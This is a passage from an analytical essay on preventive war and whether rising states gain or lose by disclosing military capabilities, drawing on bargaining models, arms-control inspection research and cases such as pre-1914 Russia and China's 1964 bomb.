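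Fast-rising states can also pass off stalling as ordinary delay. The first of the *Essays* examines states that stall negotiations while they grow stronger. Their rivals cannot tell deliberate stalling from unavoidable delay, and do not want to fight a costly war over a delay that is unavoidable. A rising state can therefore sometimes prolong the talks until the shift is complete, without a war. Disclosing the true reason for the delay could then provoke the attack that ambiguity had prevented.

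### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The costs of war make a large difference. If war cost each side 0.15 instead of 0.1, the declining state would not attack even a rival it knew to be rising fast, so disclosure could do no harm. In a laboratory experiment by Abbink and colleagues, high costs of fighting also almost eliminated preventive wars, as long as the rising player made a large enough first offer.

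But this depends on who gets the savings from peace in the second period. The example gives them to the declining state. In Fearon's model the rising state keeps them, leaving the declining state with only *l* − *a*. The declining state's own cost of war then cancels out of the comparison, because it bears that cost either by fighting now or by accepting a worse bargain later. With two periods and no discounting, it attacks whenever 2*h* − *l* exceeds 1. Since *h* is 0.8, it would attack the slow riser as well as the fast one, and disclosure would not protect either. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, use the same bargaining rule with an endless future and find that a high enough cost to the declining state does prevent war, but by their formula the cost needed becomes enormous when the states care a lot about the future.

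These examples all leave out the cost of deterrence, which Slantchev counts as a separate reason for war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter about this worry from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower wrote that if the United States had to maintain indefinitely the ability to inflict greater losses than it would suffer, the expense might lead to war or some form of dictatorship, and the government would have to consider whether to start a war at the best moment. Disclosure would help with this problem only if it allowed both sides to spend less on arms.

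A rising state could also give up some of its future strength. The fast riser in the example could avoid an attack by limiting its growth so that the declining state keeps a 40% chance of winning. The rising state would then get 0.5 in the second period, which is better than the 0.3 it expects from war. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) proves that if states can bargain freely over the sources of their power, and both know all the facts, war never happens, however large or fast the shift would have been. Under these conditions, disclosing a fast rise could lead to a deal instead of an attack. The deal would also need disclosure to work, since the declining state has to see that the limits are real.

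Chadefaux's examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States had announced that it would build a navy "second to none", and Britain, which then had the largest, could not expect to keep up. The treaty limited the fleets of five powers and led them to destroy 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. After the Second World War, the European Coal and Steel Community placed French and German coal and steel production under a common authority, which let Germany's economy grow without alarming France. The authority could not physically enforce the agreement, but its monitoring would have given early warning of a breach. In both cases the sources of power were large and easy to count.

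Other sources of power are harder to trade. States cannot give up morale, training or knowledge as they can scrap a ship, though Chadefaux thinks these matter mostly in combination with material strength. A first nuclear weapon cannot be divided, so a rising state may have to choose between conceding too little to prevent an attack and conceding so much that it becomes the vulnerable one. Finland faced the second danger in 1939. According to Fearon, it refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Economic growth is harder still to trade, because it is valuable in itself. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours.

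The declining state may be able to slow its rival's rise without a war. Liu and Wen cite Schram (2021), which shows that low-level conflict can solve the commitment problem in this way. Suppose that sanctions or sabotage could turn the fast rise into a slow one, but would reduce the declining state's own payoff by 0.05. Peace would then be worth up to 1.55 to it, more than the 1.5 it expects from attacking. Disclosing a fast rise would lead to hostility, but not war. Liu and Wen themselves suggest that a rising state can make itself a less valuable prize by keeping its market partly closed. They are mainly concerned with trade wars, and argue that China's trade barriers helped keep the peace with the United States until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

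The two-period example also assumes that the result of one attack lasts. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account does not explain how fighting removes the problem that caused it, and model war as a sequence of battles instead. If the rising state recovers from a defeat by the second period, an attack gives the declining state only one period of advantage and is worth 1.1, less than the 1.4 it can get from peace even with a fast riser. The declining state attacks a fast riser only if it is more than 75% sure that the result will last. A rising state could therefore discourage an attack by disclosing how quickly it would rebuild, even if it could not hide how fast it was growing.

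Finally, these models assume that the rival's power grows on its own, as it might through economic growth. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro and Alexandre Debs argue that economic growth rarely shifts power so far and so fast, and that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make.

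## Does disclosure help when a rival can still choose whether to arm?

Few governments would slow their economic growth to reassure a neighbour, but a government can decide not to build a bomb. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) start from their finding that most large, rapid shifts in power result from decisions about whether to arm. Matthew Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of Japan and Germany in the 1980s. Their economies grew quickly relative to America's, but neither country built a powerful military or a nuclear weapon, and Washington never saw their growth as a security threat. Iran, if anything, was falling behind economically, but a nuclear weapon would make it safe from an American invasion for the first time.

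Japan and West Germany were also American allies, which may explain the absence of preventive war as much as their slow rise does. Growth also matters indirectly, because it pays for weapons. Still, if the danger in a state's rise comes from its decision to arm, a rival can try to influence that decision, and what the rival can see matters.

### When the deterrer sees everything

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a weaker state, the target, can arm, and a stronger state, the deterrer, can attack before the new weapons are ready. Suppose they share a territory worth 1 in each of two periods. Fighting would get the target 0.2 per period if it is unarmed and 0.8 if it is armed. Arming lowers its first-period payoff by 0.1 and benefits it only in the second. In the first period the deterrer either attacks or offers the target 0.2, which the target accepts. An attack leaves the deterrer with 0.5 that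 period, because fighting is wasteful, but it ends the arms programme, so the deterrer gets 0.8 in the second.

An attack is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 to the deterrer. Not attacking is worth 1.6 if the target is not arming and 1.0 if it is. The target gets 0.4 if it does not arm, 0.9 if it arms and is not attacked, and 0.3 if it arms and is attacked.

If the deterrer can see every effort to arm, it will attack a target that arms, since 1.3 is more than 1.0. The target knows this and does not arm, and the deterrer, seeing that, has no reason to attack. A power shift that would have caused a war had it been inevitable therefore never begins. The target still cannot commit to using its future strength gently, but it no longer needs to, because the deterrer can see whether it is arming.

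Smaller shifts are also peaceful, but for a different reason. If arming would raise the target's share only to 0.4, the deterrer would get 1.4 from leaving the target alone, which is more than it would get from attacking. The target therefore arms openly, and the deterrer does not attack.

The outcome depends on three quantities. *E* is the target's gain from arming, discounted because it comes later (0.6 here, with both periods counting equally). *C* is the two states' combined loss from a preventive war (1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3), and *k* is the cost of arming (0.1). Arming is not worthwhile if *E* ≤ *k*, and attacking is not worthwhile if *E* ≤ *C*. If *E* is larger than both, peace depends on what the deterrer can see.

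### When the deterrer may miss the effort

Now suppose that the deterrer detects an effort to arm only with probability *p*. The model has no false alarms, but the target may be arming in secret when the deterrer detects nothing.

Arming would gain the target *E* = 0.6 and cost it *k* = 0.1, so it is worth trying if the chance of avoiding an attack is better than one in six. If the deterrer attacks only when it has proof, that chance is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of detection. A deterrer that detects at least five efforts in six can therefore keep the peace without attacking on suspicion. In general, this requires that (1 − *p*)*E* be no more than *k*.

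If detection is worse than that, neither side can settle on one course. A target that never armed would lull the deterrer into leaving it alone, and then it would pay to arm. A target that always armed would bring an attack every time, and then it would not pay. In equilibrium each side is unpredictable. The target arms with probability

1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*E*/*C*),

and a deterrer that has seen nothing keeps the peace with probability *k*/((1 − *p*)*E*). With the numbers above, these formulas give the following results.

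| Chance of detection | Target arms | War breaks out | War against an arming target | Mistaken preventive war | Mistaken share of all wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 81% | 46% | 35% | 43% |
| 50% | 67% | 78% | 56% | 22% | 29% |
| 80% | 83% | 72% | 69% | 3% | 4% |
| 5/6 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 80% reduces the risk of war only from 81% to 72%. It almost eliminates mistaken preventive wars, those against a target that was not arming, but wars against targets that were arming replace most of them. When the chance of detection reaches five in six, the risk of war drops from about 71% to zero.

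Better detection makes the target arm more often. When the deterrer sees no arming, it is indifferent about attacking only if it thinks there is an even chance (in general, *C*/*E*) that the target is arming secretly. Better detection makes seeing nothing more reassuring, so the target can arm more often before the deterrer's suspicion reaches that level. An arming target gets away with it one time in six whatever the chance of detection, because the deterrer attacks less often on suspicion as it detects more.

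Neither government gains from better detection that stays below the threshold. In that range the deterrer is always either attacking or indifferent to attacking, so it expects 1.3 whether it detects 20% of efforts to arm or 80%. Above the threshold it gets 1.6. The target expects 0.4 in every case, because the deterrer makes all the offers and never offers more than the target could win by fighting. Since the target gets no share of what peace saves in the two-period model, it has no reason of its own to become more visible.

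The threshold also rises as arming gets cheaper. If arming cost the target 0.05 instead of 0.1, the deterrer would have to detect 92% of efforts. Economic growth makes arms easier to afford, so it can make peace harder to keep even when it does not by itself shift the balance of power.

Debs and Monteiro's leading example of a mistaken preventive war is Iraq in 2003. In a discussion beneath his article, Kocher quotes David Lake, who objected by asking where the uncertainty was when everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons. The deterrer in their model revises its beliefs correctly, so finding no evidence of arming makes it somewhat less suspicious. A government that has already made up its mind may treat the same lack of evidence as proof of concealment.

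### Whether the threat is believable

Visibility deters arming only if the deterrer would attack, so its effect depends on the cost of war, *C*. When the deterrer detects half of all efforts to arm, raising *C* from 0.1 to 0.5 increases how often the target arms from 29% to 91% and how often war breaks out from 71% to 82%, but it reduces the share of wars that are mistaken from two-thirds to 7%. When *C* is above 0.6, the deterrer never attacks and the target arms openly.

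A target that fortifies its sites may thus run a slightly higher risk of war, unless it makes an attack so difficult that the deterrer decides against it. A weak target is easy to attack, so it seldom dares to arm, but the deterrer may attack it anyway. In *Unfair fights*, Schub (2017) argues on other grounds that preventive conflict is more likely when one state starts out much stronger than the other.

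In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro conclude that a state gets nuclear weapons only if it faces a serious threat without a reliable ally to deal with it, and if its own conventional forces or an ally's protection can deter a preventive attack. Weak states without protection cannot get the bomb even though they want it, and most other states do not want it, though they could perhaps get it.

The credibility of the threat may also change over time. Spaniel (2015), in *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War*, considers a deterrer that cannot credibly threaten war today but will be able to later. The target then has to build at once, because nobody will offer it concessions not to build once the threat becomes credible. His case is the Soviet bomb of 1949. The United States was too exhausted after the Second World War to threaten preventive war credibly,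 and the Soviet Union used the interval to build. Better American knowledge of the Soviet programme would not have made the threat credible.

A threat can also fail to deter arming if the deterrer would attack even a target that had not armed. Debs and Monteiro allow for a deterrer with other motives for war, such as control of the target's resources. A target cannot make itself safe from such an attacker by opening its sites, and if it expects an attack anyway, it has less to lose by arming.

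### False alarms and open doors

Real intelligence can also report a bomb that does not exist. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) starts from a situation like Debs and Monteiro's but lets the deterrer's intelligence err both ways. It reports "bomb" or "no bomb", and is equally likely to be right whether or not the target has built one. In this model, a target that has not built a bomb can prove it by opening its facilities.

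Some targets can open their sites with little harm to themselves. Others would rather suffer an attack, perhaps because opening would make the leader look weak to followers and hostile neighbours. The deterrer does not know which sort of target it faces. In the paper's example, 90% of targets would never open their sites, and the intelligence is right 80% of the time. The other 10% open their sites and are safe. Those that stay closed build a bomb 82% of the time, and the deterrer attacks them whenever the report is "bomb". It also attacks them 37.5% of the time when the report is "no bomb", so some targets are attacked even though they are unarmed and the intelligence has correctly reported it.

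The deterrer occasionally attacks even after a reassuring report, to discourage targets that hope to arm undetected. It also has little trust in the report, because it knows that a target is probably arming when intelligence is this unreliable.

Good enough intelligence sharply reduces the risk of an attack here too. By the paper's formulas, if intelligence is right 95% of the time, targets build only about 6% of the time and the overall chance of an attack falls from 73% to 9%. As in the simpler model, building becomes more common as intelligence improves, until accuracy reaches a threshold, here about 86%, and building suddenly becomes rare. False alarms keep the risk above zero unless intelligence is perfect. The share of attacks that are mistaken also rises from 11% to 47%, because many alarms are false when few targets are building.

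Better spying also makes openness less attractive. Once the intelligence in the example is right more than about 84% of the time, even targets that would lose little by opening their sites stop doing so, because the risk of a mistaken attack is too small to justify it. Jelnov and colleagues point out that a target would gain from improving its enemy's intelligence, for instance by leaking information, which may be less burdensome than admitting inspectors. This works only if the deterrer believes the leaks, and nothing in the model explains why it would, since the accuracy of intelligence is fixed from outside and the target cannot tamper with it.

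### Programmes that take years

Both models treat an arms programme as a single decision. In Bas and Coe (2016), *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, a nuclear programme advances over time, partly by luck, and the rival has only imperfect information about its progress. Unless the two reach a deal, the rival waits to attack until the bomb seems imminent. Depending on chance, this can lead to a bomb that takes everyone by surprise, a crisis over suspected progress, or a mistaken preventive war. Bas and Coe report that a programme's progress and the intelligence estimates of it explain how most such historical confrontations went.

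They also find that better monitoring may encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. A likely reason is that a rival with good intelligence can wait to act, which makes the early years of a programme safer for the state pursuing it. A state that disclosed its programme early would then face little danger and little pressure to stop, and the confrontation would come near the end, when a mistake about timing matters most.

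Deterrence requires better detection when the future is longer. In an appendix, Debs and Monteiro extend their game indefinitely. A target that arms successfully keeps its weapons for good, and one that is attacked can try again after a while. If each period counts 90% as much as the one before and the other numbers stay the same, the deterrer must detect at least 53 in 54 efforts to arm to keep the peace by threats alone, compared with five in six in the two-period game. The threshold rises because the gain from arming undetected is much larger, while the cost of trying is the same.

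Concessions can make up for some of the missing visibility. The deterrer can give the target more than the target could win by fighting, as long as no sign of arming appears. If an attack would prevent a new attempt for only one further period, the appendix's formula implies that this arrangement can last when the deterrer detects about 73% of efforts to arm. If an attack would prevent a new attempt for ten periods, the required detection rate rises to about 91%, because the deterrer would rather fight once than keep making concessions. A target that can rebuild quickly is therefore in a better position to strike a deal, and it may want to disclose that ability even while it hides other things.

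In a later paper, Bas and Coe argue that a deal to stop a nuclear programme is possible only if costly conflict would follow without one. A deal is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when the rival believes the programme is close to success, and least likely in between. The rival can back an early deal only with sanctions and a late one with the threat of immediate war, but the late deal must offer the arming state more. If that state expects the better terms, it will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. It then has a motive to reveal its progress once it is close to success, and the rival must decide whether the disclosure is an invitation to bargain or its last chance to attack.

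Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* that countries can gain political leverage from a nuclear programme while stopping short of a weapon, though he thinks there are serious obstacles. Debs and Monteiro's target, by contrast, either arms or does not. Inspectors could report everything about a half-finished programme correctly and still leave the deterrer unsure whether the target would finish the weapon. Iran, for example, insisted that its programme was peaceful, but as Kocher remarks, it would have said the same if it had wanted a bomb. In such cases, visibility helps mainly if finishing the weapon takes long enough for the deterrer to react.

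### Peace under threat

Even at its most successful, this kind of transparency keeps the peace by making a threat effective. The deterrer does not trust the target and would attack if the target began to arm. In the two-period example, the target accepts 0.2 in both periods and the deterrer keeps everything that both sides save by not fighting. A target that finds this intolerable has reason to hide its work, disperse it or find a protector. If the deterrer gave up its ability to strike as a gesture of goodwill, the target would again be tempted to arm.

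Kocher applied the argument to China soon after *Known Unknowns* appeared. China already had nuclear weapons, so he thought that only a navy able to project power around the world could shift the balance abruptly. Such a navy would take decades to build and would be easy to see, so the United States should be able to deter China from building it. China has since openly built the world's largest navy by number of ships, and the United States has neither prevented this nor gone to war over it. That fits the model's case of a shift that is not worth a war, especially against a nuclear power. It also shows that visibility achieves little by itself when the other side doubts that the threat of war will be carried out.

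## Why do governments hide capabilities?

Governments hide some capabilities because those capabilities would stop working if the enemy understood them. The United States, for example, has allegedly tried to disable North Korean missiles before launch through cyberattacks and electronic interference. If North Korea learned which weaknesses these methods exploit, it could repair them, and the United States would lose most or all of its advantage. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) calls capabilities of this kind clandestine. Tanks and warships are not clandestine in this sense, because they still work after the enemy learns about them. Anyone can count China's warships by satellite, for instance, without making them less effective.

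### Weapons that work only while secret

If a government says nothing about a clandestine capability, its rival will plan as though the capability did not exist. If it announces the capability without proof, the rival will probably not believe it. A demonstration would convince the rival, but might also help it find a countermeasure. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the country is attacked, but keeps it secret, so it deters nobody. According to *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020), the real Soviet Union also kept a retaliatory system secret for some time. The system, called Perimetr, was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation.

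Hidden strength can also tempt an attacker. Kevin Lewis of the research organisation RAND warned in *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation* (1989), written for the US Air Force, that the better the United States hid its most important weapons, the more the Soviet Union might overrate its chances in a war. The same mistake could encourage a preventive war.

A rising state may still prefer to hide its strength. Suppose again that A and B each lose 0.1 by fighting and split the savings from peace equally. A believes that B's chance of winning is 40%, so it offers B 0.4 of the territory. In fact B can jam A's radios, which raises its chance to 60%. If B keeps this secret, it does better to reject the offer and fight, which gives it 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If B proves that it can jam the radios, it gets 0.6 if A finds no countermeasure and 0.4 if A finds one. Revealing is better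 than fighting only if A's chance of finding a countermeasure is below 50%. Otherwise B hides the capability and goes to war, although both sides would prefer a peaceful division that gave B 0.6.

This differs from the problem of bluffing because B could prove its strength at any time, but doing so would destroy some of that strength.

### When revealing pays

B's decision also depends on whether it could replace the jammer. If A would find a countermeasure 80% of the time, revealing the jammer is worth only 0.44 to B. But if B has a 50% chance of replacing a countered jammer with something equally good, revealing is worth 0.52, and B prefers that to war.

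Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, expect a state to reveal a capability when it has another way to do the same job, and when the rival's ability to respond with countermeasures is in doubt. Having another way limits the state's loss if the first stops working.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines*, by Green and Long, uses Cold War cases to show when governments hide a capability and when they reveal it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. It promised a large advantage in a war, but the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the vulnerabilities fairly easily, so the Americans gave no hint of it. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications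 to show that Moscow was lying. The release revealed that the United States could intercept those communications. Green and Long think the administration may have accepted this because the ability was hardly unique, and because the Soviet air defence forces would have found new procedures and encryption expensive and would probably have resisted them.

Green and Long's longest case study is about submarines. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. The countermeasures also took time, and according to Cote's history of the contest, truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines came only in the mid-1980s. Green and Long report that the case confirms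 their predictions, but it covers one kind of warfare in one rivalry. The evidence on secret programmes is also patchy, and for CANOPY WING it comes from a hostile intelligence service.

Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long think this underrates the value of revealing them during a long peacetime competition. A reputation for strength can help every year, for instance by keeping allies loyal, while a secret weapon helps only if war comes. Lewis had already concluded that revealing a capability during a crisis would seldom be worthwhile. Technical news mainly impresses specialists and may lose its force before it reaches political leaders. The revelation also leaves the underlying dispute unresolved, and even if it ends the crisis, the rival will start work on a countermeasure. A rising state that wants to discourage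 a preventive attack should therefore reveal its strength early, although this gives the rival the most time to respond.

In a largely favourable review, *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020), James Holmes of the US Naval War College points out that secrecy also prevents forces from practising properly with a weapon. Mahnken gives an example from the 1860s, when France developed an early machine gun, the *mitrailleuse*, so secretly that its army had little chance to work out how to use it. The gun made little difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Holmes also wanted Green and Long to say what their theory implies for today's submarine forces, including those of China and North Korea.

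In an exchange with Green and Long, *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog pointed out the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to states that did not develop it. Revealing a capability may encourage others to copy it by showing that it is possible. Neither of Green and Long's conditions directly covers this risk. Even if a state can easily replace a weapon and its rival cannot counter it, the rival or a third country could still build its own. Green and Long replied that their framework can treat diffusion as a further disadvantage of revealing. This disadvantage is likely to be greatest for technologies that are cheap to copy.

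The effect of diffusion on preventive war is less clear. If disclosure lets the rival soon copy or counter a new weapon, the rising state's lead will be short, and the rival will have less reason to attack now. But the rising state may prefer to risk a war rather than give up that lead.

### Other motives for secrecy

A rising state may hide a capability to gain time. According to Mahnken, China long concealed its new weapons to forestall a concerted response, as part of a strategy known as "hide and bide", but more recently began displaying them. In 2015 it paraded an anti-ship ballistic missile and another missile nicknamed the "Guam killer". Concealing first and displaying later suits a state that fears a preventive attack, since it hides its growth while it is vulnerable and reveals its strength once it is strong enough to deter an attack.

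Governments also hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had guaranteed French security against Germany, and ministers feared that France would stop believing in the guarantee if it saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

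Bureaucratic bias may also lead governments to hide more than a careful calculation would justify. Lewis observed that officials usually know what damage a disclosure would do, because they worked it out when they decided to classify the programme, while the benefit is highly uncertain. Security officials' job is to keep secrets, and Mahnken thinks that only someone as senior as the defence secretary can weigh their concerns against everyone else's. Few people can advise someone that senior, because, according to Green and Long, very few American officials know about all the secret programmes, and those few are very busy. Even in classified war games, many players have to trust that a hidden weapon exists and will work, which one participant called "magic pixie dust".

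### Why inspection can expose too much

A state could reassure a rival without revealing its best weapons by agreeing not to build weapons the rival fears and letting inspectors check. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom do this even though the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. They find that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is insufficient, because a state can show that it is not arming by giving its rival enough access to its territory.

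Coe and Vaynman's answer is that inspections can expose a state to attack. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. A workable deal has to give the inspecting state a good enough chance of detecting cheating (the transparency requirement) without letting it learn so much that it would rather use the knowledge than keep the deal (the security requirement). Coe and Vaynman show that it may be impossible to meet both requirements.

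In an example using their formulas, A and B share a stream of benefits worth 10 in total, with each period counting 90% as much as the one before. Without a deal, B tries to arm and A attacks, which leaves A with 5 and B with 2. If B managed to arm, it could demand 8. Each attempt lowers B's benefits by 0.1 and succeeds 30% of the time. A can offer B enough to stop it from arming if A would detect at least 38% of attempts. A's own spies detect only 10%, so the deal needs inspectors.

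B would admit inspectors if they learned only whether it was arming. But suppose they also find out where B's defences are, so that each 10 percentage points of detection they add raises A's payoff from war by 0.2, at B's expense. Since A could now gain more by attacking, it will give up less to keep the deal. B therefore gets less for complying, and the detection rate needed to stop it from cheating rises to 49%. The deal also fails if the detection rate exceeds about 76%, because what A could get by attacking with the inspectors' information and what B could get by expelling them and arming then add up to more than there is to share.

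If each 10 points of detection adds 0.3 to A's payoff from war instead of 0.2, the deal needs a detection rate of at least 58%, but the upper limit on that rate falls to 54%. No level of openness then works, although both states would be better off with a deal.

Debs and Monteiro found that a state can deter its rival from arming if it can see the rival's effort clearly enough. Coe and Vaynman explain that the rival may refuse to be observed because of another commitment problem, in which the inspecting state cannot bind itself to ignore what it learns. They find that without this problem, some level of inspection would always support a deal, no matter how decisive the weapon or how quickly the other state could build it.

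Their evidence on Iraq draws heavily on a study by Gregory Koblentz. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed UN inspectors. Koblentz found no evidence for the common assumption that Saddam Hussein wanted to keep Iran guessing. Saddam was more immediately worried about the United States, which was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The security service responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and inspectors needed to search palaces where he lived. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

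Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim is easier to believe than the second. Sufficiently intrusive inspections could have settled the facts, as American investigators did after the invasion, but a government already convinced of Iraq's guilt might not have accepted the results.

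Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit large warships, as in the Washington treaty, but never aircraft or armies. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, so the naval limits needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription could expand an army quickly, so limits on these forces would have required inspection. France insisted on it. Britain refused because inspectors would have seen how few arms it had, and the United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

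During the Cold War, proposals for a nuclear freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded after spy satellites made it possible to check compliance. Mobile missiles were harder to watch. In the early 1980s, during talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides reached an agreement after the Americans proposed inspecting only one missile factory, using a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving it without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military strength. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that political changes at home, such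 as a new leadership, can make such agreements possible.

Inspections that verify an arms deal can also expose a state's defenses. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. It did not necessarily cause all of that arming, since a state may also refuse a deal because it expects to win the race. But it explains why the same governments accepted limits on some weapons while refusing limits on others, which a general fear of cheating explains less well. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, fits the same pattern. Inspections of advanced AI would involve the same trade-off.

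### Showing that a capability exists without showing how it works

Holmes thinks that the choice between concealing and revealing is less stark than Green and Long's title suggests. A navy could show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the technical details of its missiles secret. Lewis argued similarly in 1989 that a hidden weapon deters nobody until others know something about it, but that a government need not reveal everything.

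Disclosing a capability works when others can observe what it does without learning how, and when knowing that it exists does not lead them to a cheap countermeasure. Stealth aircraft met both conditions in the 1980s. The Soviet Union knew that the United States was building aircraft that were hard to detect by radar, and knew roughly what that meant for its air defences. In 1988 the CIA reported that this knowledge had helped the Soviets anticipate the threat, but the agency had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter it. The submarine tracking of the 1960s failed the second condition. Once Soviet officers knew that the Americans could follow their submarines, the obvious response was to make them quieter, which did not require knowing how the American equipment worked. The alleged interference with North Korean missiles might fail both, since North Korea would learn from a successful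 demonstration that its systems had a flaw, and would have a failure to investigate.

The separation may also be temporary. Mahnken notes that a rival often learns enough to build a countermeasure only after a weapon has entered service, most likely by seeing it in combat or getting hold of one. The Soviet Union reportedly learned from an American reconnaissance drone that came down on its territory in 1969. A government that shows what a weapon can do therefore has to expect others to work out eventually how it does it.

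Revealing only that a capability exists is better suited to deterring a rival now than to calming its fears about the future. If the weapon is still in development, the rival learns that power is about to shift, but not by how much or how to counter the weapon. A history of unveiling hidden weapons can add to the uncertainty. Mahnken suggests that such a history would make a rival suspect there are more, and so act cautiously. But a state that fears decline could just as well see them as a reason to attack before they are ready.

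Deception makes it easier to hide how a capability works, but harder to reassure rivals later. Green and Long think the United States may have protected stealth partly by feeding Soviet intelligence misleading information about it, while letting through enough to show that the aircraft were real. Lewis warned that a government may come to look like "an inveterate schemer" if it manages its revelations too cleverly. A rising state with that reputation would have trouble persuading a frightened rival that it had shown everything, even if it had.

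## Did openness prevent or invite preventive attacks in the past?

Some states have grown stronger in full view of their rivals, and a few have announced weapons they could have kept secret. To judge whether openness protected them, we need to separate what their rivals could see, what they believed, and what they decided to do. Disclosure directly affects only what rivals can see.

### Russia's rearmament before 1914

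Russia did little to hide its rearmament. It borrowed on the Paris market to build railways towards the German border, and it needed its parliament, the Duma, to fund a larger army. The Great Programme, which became law in the summer of 1914, was to add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917. In March 1914 a German newspaper, the *Kölnische Zeitung*, warned that Russia would be ready to fight Germany in about three years. The Russian war minister responded by planting an article that boasted of the army's readiness.

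German leaders believed Russia's plans to arm. That spring Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, told the secretary of state, Jagow, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Jagow, who wrote down the conversation later, recalled rejecting the idea. But in the letter of 18 July in which he predicted Russian "blustering", he also wrote that Russia would be ready in a few years and would then crush Germany by weight of numbers. He doubted Russia's current warnings but believed its plans to arm, and both judgments made an immediate war look better than a later one.

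The rivalry between Germany and Russia before 1914 fits the theory of war as a commitment problem. Openness may have made things worse by showing Germany roughly when Russia would become too strong, but secrecy would probably not have removed German fears, because Germany could see the railways anyway. German power did not deter Russia from arming, even though the buildup was visible. Russia had France as an ally, and its leaders did not want to give way to German pressure again, as they had in 1909.

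Historians disagree about how much this fear explains. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted a war and used the July crisis to get one. Others think they gambled on a local Austrian victory over Serbia and accepted the risk of a larger war. Historians also dispute the forecast of Russian strength. Generals who stressed Russian numbers were also asking for bigger budgets, and Russia might not have finished its programme on time. Better knowledge of Russian weaknesses might have calmed Berlin, but Russia had little reason to reveal them because it wanted to impress both its ally and its enemy.

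### American plans to stop China's bomb

China said openly that it wanted nuclear weapons. In 1963 its foreign minister, Chen Yi, told Japanese journalists that China would build them even if its people had to go without trousers. China did not disclose its progress, but American satellites and spy planes photographed its nuclear plants and the test site at Lop Nur.

President Kennedy was alarmed. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action to stop the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes, sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan.

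In August 1964 American intelligence agencies could see that China's test site was almost ready, but they thought China was short of plutonium and would probably not test until after the end of the year. But China was making its first bomb from uranium, enriched at a plant that the Americans had photographed but did not think was producing bomb material yet. China tested the bomb on 16 October.

The agencies were wrong about the timing, but President Johnson's decision depended more on how much a Chinese bomb would matter. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that China's arsenal would be small and vulnerable, that its leaders would use it cautiously, and that an attack might only delay it. On 15 September the president's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let the test go ahead than launch an unprovoked attack. Two weeks later Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced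 that China might soon test a bomb, to lessen the shock to America's allies. After the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

China's nuclear programme looks like a shift in power that was not worth a war to prevent. China's partial secrecy also helped protect it, since an attack might have missed plants that the Americans did not know about. Historians disagree about how close the United States came to attacking. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, working from declassified documents, found that Kennedy and his advisers seriously considered an attack, while sceptics doubt that he would have ordered one without Soviet help. Johnson, who was facing an election, was less alarmed than Kennedy by much the same evidence, so China's disclosures do not explain the difference between the two presidents.

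### Iraq's disarmament and the invasion of 2003

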